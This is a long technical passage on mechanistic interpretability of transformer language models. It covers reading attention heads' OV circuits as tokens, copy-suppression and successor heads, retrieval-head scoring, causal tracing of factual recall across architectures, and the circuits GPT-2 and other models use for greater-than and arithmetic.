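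Value vectors, unlike MLP activations, have no privileged basis, because no nonlinear function acts on their dimensions between W_V and W_O. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, added a nonlinearity by passing each value dimension through a sigmoid, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1. In five small models built this way, 44–62% of value dimensions became selective detectors that fired in recognisable contexts. This fits the argument about privileged bases, but Oskin also added training penalties that pushed the values to be sparse or close to 0 or 1, and trained each design only once.

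Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads in a layer share one key matrix and one value matrix but have their own query and output matrices. The heads in a group read the same low-dimensional subspace of the residual stream and can differ only in where they attend and how they write the result back. Editing a shared value matrix affects every head in the group, so the effect can't be attributed to one head. The matrix R above must also be the same for the whole group, since all the output matrices have to compensate for the same change to the value matrix.

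### Translating the OV matrix into tokens

Since only the product has a fixed meaning, most attempts to read a head from its weights start with the whole OV matrix. The most direct one puts the embedding matrix W_E in front of it and the unembedding W_U behind it:

M = W_E W_OV W_U

Each row of M corresponds to a token that the head might attend to, and each column to a token that might come next. Each entry is the amount that full attention to the row's token adds to the logit of the column's token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, M has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers look at the largest ones or compute summary scores.

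The 2021 study that introduced the QK and OV circuits applied this map to models with a single attention layer and no MLPs. Most heads copied, meaning that they raised the score of the token they attended to. Some heads did something similar. For example, "Ralph" is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one, and certain heads attended from "R" back to an earlier single-token "Ralph" and predicted "alph".

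The study used the eigenvalues of M to detect copying automatically. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a weighted set of tokens that raises its own scores. A natural copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, which equals 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and is near 0 for a random matrix. Although M is large, computing the score takes little compute because M has the same nonzero eigenvalues as W_O W_U W_E W_V, which is often only 64 by 64. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads.

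A high copying score doesn't guarantee that every token promotes itself. For example, in a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, attending to A might add −1 to the logit of A and 2 to that of B, while attending to B adds −3 to the logit of A and 4 to that of B. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is a perfect 1, yet attending to A makes A less likely. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries of M, so a high score only guarantees that tokens promote themselves on average. Checking each diagonal entry reveals such cases but misses broader kinds of copying. In slightly larger models, some heads copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun without repeating any token.

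The map is less reliable in deeper models. By the middle layers, the residual stream at a position contains much more than the embedding of its token, and later components may transform what a head writes before it reaches the unembedding. Oskin examined how a conventional 125-million-parameter model completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". One MLP unit promoted superlatives, with "worst" in second place. The attention heads promoted incoherent tokens, and "worst" ranked below 44,000th. This is a single prompt in a small model, but it shows that a head's output can be unreadable as tokens even when the model predicts the right word.

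Even so, the token map can find useful heads in large models. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used this kind of reading to build a framework that doesn't require running the model. It can score how strongly each head implements a given operation, or infer a given head's main operations. For example, one can look for a head that maps countries to capitals by taking a list of pairs and checking whether each capital scores highly in its country's row. The framework recovered heads that earlier studies had identified for specific operations, and found more heads of the same kinds. This agreement is good evidence that the weights contain the operation, but it doesn't establish that the model uses it, since a head that would turn "France" into "Paris" if it attended to "France" might never attend to country names. A list of token pairs also can't describe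 a head that works on something earlier layers have computed.

### Splitting a head into singular directions

A singular value decomposition splits the OV matrix into simpler pieces, so that for a stream vector x

x W_OV = Σₖ σₖ (x · uₖ) vₖ

Each piece detects the direction uₖ, writes along vₖ, and has a fixed strength σₖ. It resembles a neuron with no activation function. The decomposition depends only on the product of the value and output matrices, so it avoids the ambiguity of R.

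In 2022, researchers projected the write directions of GPT-2 medium's heads through the unembedding and found groups of related words. One head in layer 22 had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another had fire and ice at opposite ends of an axis. Random matrices produced no such groups. However, a head's largest direction often only separated common tokens from rare ones, and some heads had few readable directions. The researchers counted the interpretable directions for MLP weights but not for heads, so the evidence for heads consists mostly of examples.

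One head was also tested by intervention, on a prompt that called for the word "fire". Deleting the head's "fire" direction lowered the probability of "fire" much more than deleting its other directions did, and deleting its "ice" direction raised that probability. But removing one direction from one head rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

The method has mathematical limits too. If two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise in the weights can rotate their directions into each other, so only the plane they span is well determined. The directions must also be at right angles, and a GPT-2 head has at most 64 of them. If a head handles more than 64 features in superposition, the decomposition can't separate them.

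*Beyond Components* used singular directions as units for tracing how models perform tasks and found independent computations inside a single head. A head may therefore be too large a unit, but it can also be too small, because a computation can be spread across several heads.

### Heads that copy, suppress and increment

In one of the best-studied tasks, a model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) described the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for this. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, others use this to turn attention away from "Tom", and name mover heads attend to "Anna" and raise its score.

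The OV circuit of a name mover doesn't need to represent who receives the drink, because it copies whichever name the head attends to. Researchers trained a model with one layer and one head, and so no earlier heads to help, on a simplified version of the task. Its OV circuit correctly raised the score of each name, but the head attended about equally to both, so the scores did not single out the right one.

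The GPT-2 circuit also contains negative name movers, which write in the opposite direction and make the model less confident in the right answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* speculates that they limit the loss when the model is confidently wrong. When the researchers ablated the ordinary name movers, backup heads that do not normally move the name began to do so. A small drop in performance after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablated head contributed little.

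McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, gave a more general account of negative heads, based on head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. When earlier layers favour a token that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and its OV circuit lowers the token's score. On the task above, the token about to be copied is the right answer, so the head looks harmful. In ordinary text, it counteracts the model's tendency to repeat words too readily.

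The same head looks like a source of correct facts with different prompts. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) re-examined experiments with prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Multiplying the attention that this head and a similar one give to the false answer increases the share of correct completions. The gain peaked at a factor of about ten, and beyond that the model increasingly gave answers that were neither the fact nor the stated falsehood. Some researchers had concluded that such heads specifically suppress false statements.

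If that were right, strengthening the heads should not suppress a true statement in the prompt. Campregher and colleagues found that it suppressed true statements too, which supports copy suppression and counts against any mechanism for judging truth. The strength of the effect varied with the subject matter, and heads in the larger of their two models were more specialised. An earlier study of singular directions had already suggested such specialisation. Heads chosen using capital cities failed to generalise to other subjects, and their OV directions were mostly about geography.

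Some OV circuits turn the attended token into a different one. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads in several model families that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and advance months and numbers in the same way. Across models of different sizes and architectures, these heads rely on a set of "mod 10" features, which track the remainder after dividing by ten, so 3, 13 and 23 share a feature. The heads help the models predict such sequences in their training data, but they also perform unrelated tasks. Heads that extract a subject's attributes during factual recall also write something other than the token they attend to.

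### Ranking heads by what they add to the answer

A retrieval head fetches information from earlier in a long prompt. The usual way to find one is to hide a short passage in a long text, ask about it, and credit a head when the token it attends to most is inside the passage and matches the token the model generates. This test works for literal copying, but it misses heads that attend to one token and write another. For example, if the passage connects someone called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower and the answer is "Yuki", a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", presumably because earlier layers have already added information about Yuki to the residual stream at that position.

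Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, proposed to score what the head writes. For an answer token with unembedding vector u, the contribution from position j is

φⱼ = Aⱼ cⱼ, where cⱼ = (xⱼ W_OV) · u

Here Aⱼ is the attention weight and cⱼ is how much the head adds to the answer's logit per unit of attention. For a passage of n tokens in a prompt of N, the head's score is

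S = Σ(inside) φⱼ − n/(N − n) × Σ(outside) φⱼ

averaged over the answer tokens in trials that the model gets right. The second term rescales the contribution of the surrounding text to the length of the passage. In the paper's illustrative example, a head adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" from a 12-token passage and 58.3 from the other 2,988 tokens. The rescaled second term is 12/2,988 × 58.3 = 0.23, so the score is about 4.5. Without the rescaling, the surrounding text would swamp the passage simply by being longer.

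The score reduces to a comparison of attention weights if cⱼ has the same value c at every position. It then equals

S = c × (attention inside − n/(N − n) × attention outside)

Even then, it ranks heads by attention alone only if they all have the same c. Gema and colleagues write that literal copying heads satisfy this condition, but that isn't strictly true, since such a head adds to the answer's score only from positions that contain the answer. Their derivation for the token-matching test is more convincing. If a head copies literally, different tokens have nearly perpendicular unembedding vectors, and almost all the attention is on one position, then S is positive exactly when the token-matching test gives credit. The copying assumption fails on questions that require some inference, where the best head's token-matching score was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on literal retrieval.

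To see whether the new score finds heads that matter, the researchers ablated the top-ranked ones and measured how far the model's answers still overlapped with the correct ones. For Qwen3-8B this overlap was 0.401 before any ablation. After they ablated 50 heads, it depended on how they had chosen them:

| How the 50 heads were chosen | Overlap after ablation |
|---|---|
| Token matching on literal questions | 0.292 |
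| Attention inside the passage versus outside | 0.148 |
| Logit contribution inside versus outside | 0.000 |

The middle row separates the method's two changes. Just under half of the improvement over token matching remains when the score uses attention alone, so the comparison with the surrounding text accounts for a good part of it. The OV term clearly helped in three of the six models tested, including Qwen3-8B, and made little difference in two. It made the results worse in Gemma-3-27B, where the overlap after ablating 20 heads was 0.369 when the score included the OV term and 0.118 when it didn't.

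Ablating heads that write the answer is bound to make the answer less likely, so the test could be circular. Gema and colleagues therefore also ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which contribute strongly to the answer's logit but mostly from outside the passage. Retrieval stayed near its original level. Ablating the top-scoring heads had little effect on arithmetic or on recall of facts learned in training. It did harm literal retrieval in five of the six models, so these heads are not specific to questions that need inference.

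The ablation replaced each head's queries with an average query and left its value and output matrices unchanged, which makes the head attend almost evenly to everything. This shows that the heads are needed, but it doesn't establish that what they write is the reason.

Logit-Contribution Scoring also can't detect a head that acts through a later MLP, a weakness it inherits from direct logit attribution. When the researchers patched heads one at a time in two models, the ten most important heads by that test included only two of the score's top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma-3-12B the score also identified heads in the first layer that patching did not. These may be artefacts, or patching may miss them because other heads compensate when only one is patched. The score is therefore better evidence about a group of heads than about any single head in it.

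## Patching and knockout experiments on factual recall

When researchers intervene in a running model to find out which components it relies on, they most often use prompts about simple facts. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is location in a city, and the attribute the model should supply is "Seattle". Most researchers take such prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

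### Causal tracing

The same paper introduced causal tracing, a denoising experiment that runs the model three times on one prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model loses much of the information about what the sentence concerns.
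3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but patch in one activation from the clean run.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of the right answer that it brings back:

indirect effect = P(answer in the restored run) − P(answer in the corrupted run)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. This strong effect at the subject was a new finding. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction comes from there.

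A clean state at the subject might contain the retrieved fact, or it might only identify the subject for later layers. The researchers restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately, ten layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, and restoring its outputs around layer 32 recovered about 8 points.

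Their severing test addresses the question more directly. They restored the clean state at the last subject token in some layer, but kept all MLP outputs for that token fixed at their corrupted values. If the state already contains the fact, blocking the MLPs should do little harm. Restoring the state in low layers lost its effect, while restoring it in higher layers kept most of its effect. This difference between layers did not appear when they blocked attention outputs instead. So the low-layer states seem to contain something that the middle MLPs still have to process before it helps with the answer.

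From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, and tested the idea by editing a single layer with a method called ROME.

The last subject token isn't always decisive. For a question about who makes Windows Media Player, the trace pointed to "Windows". The method also needs strong noise, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. At a third of that strength, the model's answers changed too little for a useful trace.

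### What a window of ten layers can show

Restoring the output of a single MLP generally had a negligible effect in GPT-2 XL, so the researchers restored windows of ten. A positive result shows that ten neighbouring MLP outputs carry enough information to recover part of the answer, but not how many of the ten the model needs. Neighbouring windows also share nine of their ten layers, so the curve is a moving sum and will look smooth even if the contributions of individual layers are uneven. As with any patched activation, the effect of a restored output may come from earlier layers.

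The average also hides differences between facts. The best fixed window, centred on layer 17, raised the average probability of the answer to 15.0%. When the researchers picked the best window for each fact instead, the average was 23.6%. Picking the maximum for each fact inflates the second figure somewhat, but the gap suggests that the useful layers or positions vary between facts.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, show how restoring a window of layers can produce a misleading peak. They traced LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words rather than predicting the next one, and measured effects as a fraction of what the corruption had removed. Ten-layer windows produced two peaks, at layers 0–8 and 18–25, both mostly due to MLPs. But when they tested layers one at a time, no MLP in either region had an effect above about 0.03. Restoring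 all the MLPs in the early region recovered 0.917, while restoring all those in the late region recovered 0.207. The late peak was a sum of small contributions from layers that mostly passed on what earlier layers had retrieved.

### Enrichment and extraction

When the subject comes before the relation, the model processes "Space Needle" before the words that specify which attribute to recall, so it must select that attribute later. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this selection in GPT-2 XL, using 1,209 facts, and in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, using 1,199.

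The researchers first asked when information reaches the final position. Attention knockout sets the attention scores between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. They applied it to all heads in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J. Blocking the final position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%, and the critical layers came earlier. So the relation reaches the final position first, and information about the subject follows. Some information can still bypass the block by moving between positions in earlier layers, so they blocked several layers at once.

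To examine what the subject's last token holds by that stage, they applied the logit lens there, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated the share that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share, the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues call this process subject enrichment.

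To find its source, they zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs or attention layers at that token. Removing early MLPs reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30%. The attributes rate is a loose measure, since a word in an article about someone need not be a fact about them, but this affects both conditions equally. A more serious worry is that zeroing ten MLPs might destroy the representation of the subject along with its attributes. The result also implicates the lower MLPs, in addition to the middle ones that causal tracing identified.

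In the last step, attention heads at the final position extract the attribute. The researchers counted an extraction whenever the top token of an attention layer's output matched the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of the facts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%. The heads do more than pass on the subject's strongest association, because the right attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average when the researchers projected the subject's own state. Extraction also depends on enrichment, since giving the heads early-layer versions of the subject's state reduced extraction by up to half.

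The attention heads' weights seem to hold some of the facts. For each extraction, Geva and colleagues checked whether any head's OV matrix, translated into tokens, had the answer among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. They found such a head in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL the mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24–45. These mappings are an exception to the view that MLPs store facts and attention only moves them. The test is weaker evidence that the model uses them, because it relies on raw token embeddings rather than the enriched states that the heads take as input.

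### Several contributions to one answer

*Summing Up the Facts* found that factual recall in Pythia-2.8b is messier than one head selecting a single attribute. The paper used a small set of hand-written prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". It split each head's direct contribution to the answer's logit between the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens, and sorted the heads by the ratio of the two parts.

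Subject heads draw at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation, and they promote attributes of the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, one of them raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads have the opposite ratio and promote many countries, or many sports, regardless of the subject. When the researchers patched the most important relation heads with activations from elsewhere, performance didn't fall on average, which supports the claim that these heads carry nothing specific to the subject. Mixed heads attend to both the subject and the relation, and promote attributes associated with each. The MLPs at the final position act much like relation heads, raising the scores of many attributes of the right kind without favouring the correct one.

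These contributions can identify the answer together even if none does so alone. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has 4 and the others have 2, which makes "Italy" about 7.4 times as likely as either. The paper calls this the additive motif and suggests that training may favour it because several shallow computations are easier to learn than one that combines subject and relation exactly.

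If this is right, part of the score for "Italy" comes from components that carry no information about the Colosseum. Causal tracing barely detects them because it corrupts only the subject, so the relation is present in all three runs. Comparing the logit of "Italy" with that of another country also obscures them, because they raise both logits.

The additive account may also partly explain the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". On this account, a model recalls B by enriching the tokens of A and then extracting B, and learning to do this need not teach it to recall A from B. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The classification of heads is also limited, since it covers only direct effects on the logits, and preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

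### Minimal paths through the layers

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied how many layers enrichment needs by looking for the smallest set of layers that has to process the subject before the model can answer. For each of Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), they selected 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model already answered correctly with one token.

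The prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" should continue with "German". The first step, locking, copies the state of Merkel's name at one layer into all higher layers, so that those layers no longer change it. The necessary processing of the name ends at the earliest layer where the model still answers "German" after locking. In the paper's illustration, this is layer 9.

The second step removes layers below that point. The researchers run the model on a matching prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". They then pass Merkel's embedding directly to a higher layer and fill the skipped layers with activations from the Gates prompt. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers. A greedy search repeats this, each time making the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the example, jumping from the embedding to layer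 5 fails, jumping to layer 4 works, and the next successful jump is to layer 8. Only the subject's tokens skip layers, while the rest of the prompt still goes through every layer.

A second search drops the early end point and looks for paths that finish anywhere in the network.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average layer where the primary path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
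| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The path lengths count the embedding as a step, so the primary paths contain about five transformer layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. That rules out a single retrieval layer for most facts. The title's claim that retrieval is non-contiguous holds much better for Qwen than for Llama. In Llama, two thirds of the primary paths use every layer up to the end point, and the average path skips only 0.7 layers.

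The state at the end of the path was necessary but often not sufficient. When Hochman and colleagues overwrote it and everything above it with the counterfactual subject, the model failed on more than 99% of primary paths. When they instead supplied this state to all higher layers but gave the lower ones counterfactual states, the model failed on 44.5% of the prompts in Llama and 56.05% in Qwen. They conclude that the model also uses earlier states along the path. In a further test that supports this, later tokens had to read the subject from at least one layer on the path in 50.1% of primary paths in Llama and 63.8% in Qwen. In about 15% of all paths, they had to read it from layer 0, before the model could plausibly have computed the attribute.

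Some of the failures may have another cause. The lower layers received a state for Bill Gates rather than a blank, and that state can push the model towards "English". When the researchers put the finished state into every layer, Qwen failed even more often, on 62.65% of prompts. Layers near the bottom never receive such a state in a normal run, so the unfamiliar input probably caused at least some failures.

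The alternative paths suggest a lot of redundancy. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative one still produced the right answer. But the experiments only show that the layers can compute the attribute this way when forced to, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may not use the deeper paths in an ordinary run. The location of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received the latest state on the path instead of counterfactual activations, the alternative paths ended about four layers later in Llama and three in Qwen, while the primary paths hardly changed.

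These experiments patch whole layers, so they can't show whether attention or the MLP produces the effect. A layer on the path may retrieve part of the fact, or it may only convert the subject's state into a form that another layer can use. The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that one middle layer holds the fact. Because the search is greedy, it probably misses valid paths, so the true redundancy is probably greater than measured.

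### Differences between architectures

Most of the evidence for MLP storage came from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 facts per model. They report that in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more to recall than MLPs do. The DeepSeek models that showed a similar pattern were Qwen models further trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

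Their three experiments gave conflicting results. Restoring activations at the last subject token showed a large effect of early attention in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. But severing the attention layers where this effect was concentrated removed only 8.25% of it, whereas severing the corresponding MLP layers removed 83.55%. The figures for Llama-3.2-1B were similar, at 10.82% and 89.40%. In the third experiment, they zeroed the outputs of five consecutive attention layers or MLPs at the last subject token, then counted how many of the top 50 output tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing early attention reduced this count substantially in Qwen but not in GPT-2 XL or Llama-3.2-1B.

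Choe and colleagues trust the third experiment over the second, arguing that information can take other routes when they sever an attention layer. That is possible, but the third experiment doesn't measure whether the model gives the right answer, and a drop in what it does measure doesn't show where facts are stored. The last token of a name like "Angela Merkel" can represent the person only after attention has brought in the first name. Zeroing early attention would prevent this, so recall would suffer even if every fact were stored in MLPs.

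Meng and colleagues had seen stronger early attention in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention might store more of the facts in those two models, or that models with fewer layers have to gather the subject's name within one or two layers. Depth can't fully explain the pattern, because Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers and lacks it, while the 28-layer Qwen model has it. The pattern also doesn't follow model families neatly. In the 2025 study, GPT-2 Large showed a clear contribution from early attention, and Llama-3.2-3B lost many subject-related words when the researchers blocked it.

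A later comparison suggests a smaller difference. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion language models of similar size, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Diffusion language models fill in masked positions over several steps, and each token can attend to text on both sides. In all four models, the main early site was in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. Early attention had a secondary effect in Qwen and in Dream, which was initialised from Qwen's weights. The MLP result therefore seems to hold for Qwen too, but attention also contributes, and nobody has established what function it serves.

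The effect at the last subject token was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts about which both models in a pair were equally confident. When the models gave the right answer at least 90% probability, restoration recovered at most 86% of the lost probability in Llama compared with 49% in LLaDA, and 93% in Qwen compared with 67% in Dream. Park and Jo conclude that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions.

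Guo and colleagues recovered far more in LLaDA, probably in part because they restored all the subject's tokens rather than only the last. They also corrupted the subject by masking it instead of adding noise. Restoring the MLPs of layers 1–8 recovered 0.781 of the effect, and also restoring layer 0's attention output raised this to 0.943. Layer 0's attention output mattered mainly because the subject's tokens attended to the words of the relation. It kept 84% of its effect when only those connections were left in place, but only 21% when the subject's tokens could attend only to one another.

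The early MLPs in these diffusion models appear to look up a combination of subject and relation, whereas the MLPs of GPT-2 XL enrich the subject before the relation is available. When the researchers masked the subject and left the object visible, the object's position took over the same role, so the lookup can run in both directions. The contrast with ordinary language models depends partly on word order, because in a prompt like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes first and any model can use it while processing the name. Hochman and colleagues found no strong effect of this order on their paths, though few of their prompts put the subject first.

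The form of a question can shift the traced layers as much as the choice of model does. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each written as a formula, a verbal description and a worked example. In GPT-J, restoring MLP states had the greatest effect in layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions, and in layers 13–15 for worked examples. In two Qwen models and Llama-3-8B, the peak also came later for worked examples, always at the last subject token. A worked example also requires a calculation, so the later peak may reflect arithmetic rather than a second copy of the rule.

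## Patching and ablation on arithmetic, comparison and grammar

Recalling a fact requires a model to look something up, while other tasks require it to combine inputs from the prompt, such as two numbers to add or compare. Patching and ablation also work on these tasks. They show MLPs acting at the end of the prompt, after attention heads have brought the inputs together, which is a different place from where MLPs act in factual recall.

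### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits these years into two tokens, so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. Across 10,000 such sentences, the total probability of valid end years exceeded that of invalid ones by 81.7 percentage points on average. The probabilities jumped just after the start year and dropped again 15–20 years later, perhaps because the wars and pilgrimages in GPT-2's training text seldom lasted longer.

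To find the components responsible, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's contribution along one chosen route and leaves its other effects alone. For example, they could replace what MLP 10 adds directly to the final logits while MLP 11 still received MLP 10's original output. The replacement activations came from the same sentence with the last two digits of the start year changed to 01. A component that normally makes years after 32 more likely will, on the changed sentence, do the same for years after 01, so patching in its output makes invalid answers such as 1715 more likely.

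They started at the logits and worked backwards. The MLPs in layers 8–11 (counting from 0) had the largest direct effects, along with one attention head in layer 9. An MLP can't read other positions, so other components must bring the start year to the end of the sentence. Patching the routes into these MLPs identified seven heads in layers 5–9 that do this. The heads attend to the start year, and projecting their outputs through the unembedding gives that year as the top token, so they pass on "32" itself rather than a list of later years.

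The MLPs turn the start year into a range of years. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year, while MLP 11 mainly raises those of the first 50 of these years. MLP 8 shows no such pattern because it acts mostly through the other three MLPs. Patching MLP 8's direct route to the logits reduced performance by 14%, while patching its routes through later MLPs reduced it by 39%. For MLP 10, the reductions were 56% for the direct route and 16% for the routes through later MLPs.

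When only the circuit received the original sentence and nearly everything else received the 01 version, the model kept 89.5% of its probability difference. In the reverse experiment the difference fell to −36.6 points, so the model gave more probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

No single neuron can compute greater-than. The effect of neuron n on the logit of end year y, given start year s, is

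effect(s, y) = aₙ(s) × (vₙ · u_y)

where u_y is the unembedding vector of y. The start year can change the size or sign of the neuron's push, but the pattern across end years stays the same, whereas the correct answer needs a different cut-off for each start year. Most of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 had almost no effect. The ten most important ones each had an uneven pattern, and their sum was a rough version of greater-than. With 100 or 200 neurons the cut-off became much sharper.

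How the circuit represents numbers is less clear. The years lay in numerical order in the MLPs' inputs, which could help the circuit compare them, but removing the dimensions that showed this order barely changed performance. Erasing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs only reduced the probability difference from 81.7 to 64.7 points.

The circuit also works on some other prompts. With everything else ablated, GPT-2 kept 98.8% of its performance on sentences like "The siege started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on price ranges. On a rising list of numbers it kept only 67.8%, and adding another MLP and two more heads to the circuit raised this to 90.3%. The circuit is also active on prompts where it gives the wrong answer. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still predicts later years. After "1732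 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, GPT-2 uses other components and repeats "32". Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The MLPs might hold a lookup table of which years come after which, and GPT-2 sometimes uses it in the wrong context.

### Comparing two numbers in a larger model

A later study has better causal evidence about the representation of numbers, in a model more than 50 times larger. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts ending in "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The model's representations of numbers lie on a curve, but a single straight direction in layer 13 carries the size information that it uses for this task. One attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, where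 the residual stream then contains

x = f₁(y₁) v₁ + f₂(y₂) v₂

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ are increasing functions. Each pair is therefore a point in a plane, and a straight line separates the pairs whose first number is larger from the rest.

MLP neurons make the comparison in two steps. Each important neuron in layer 14 covers part of the range, and might, for instance, fire only when both numbers fall within a certain interval. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into a comparison that holds for all two-digit numbers. Of the 37,888 neurons in the two layers, 12 ranked among the 20 most important both when the first number changed and when the second did. Holding these 12 fixed greatly weakened the effect of patching the plane.

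Patching the size direction from a prompt with 99 and 61 into a run on 12 and 61 made the model answer 12. The patch gave the first number the size of 99 in the comparison, which only determines which position holds the larger number. The comparison therefore selected the first position, and a later step produced the number actually there, 12. Patching the whole plane switched the answer this way in 81% of cases when the first number differed between the prompts, and in 95% when the second did.

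Hindupur and colleagues claim only that these components are sufficient, since the model may have other ways to reach the same answer. The numbers in each test pair were at least ten apart, so the results don't show how the model distinguishes closer numbers, such as 41 and 42.

### Arithmetic in the late MLPs

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, studied how GPT-J and three other models answer questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" They patched one MLP or attention layer at a time, using activations from a question with different numbers. In GPT-J, the effects were concentrated in the first MLP at the number tokens and, at the last token, in attention in layers 11–18 and the MLPs around layer 20.

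Changing the numbers in a question usually changes the result too, so a component with a large effect could be carrying either the numbers or the result. To separate the two, the researchers chose pairs of questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The same attention layers remained the most important, but the share of the total MLP effect due to late MLPs at the last token fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. The other models showed similar drops. This is good evidence that attention carries the numbers and the late MLPs write the result.

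The pattern was specific to arithmetic. The late MLPs' share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt and 4.2% when it answered factual questions. Fine-tuning Pythia 2.8B on problems with three numbers raised its accuracy to about 40% and the late MLPs' share from 13.5% to 24.7%.

Stolfo and colleagues also compared the 400 most important "neurons" of layer 19 across tasks. Half of them were the same for numerals and number words, while the overlap with factual questions was no greater than chance. But these neurons were coordinates of the MLP output, which has no privileged basis, so comparing MLP activations would be more informative.

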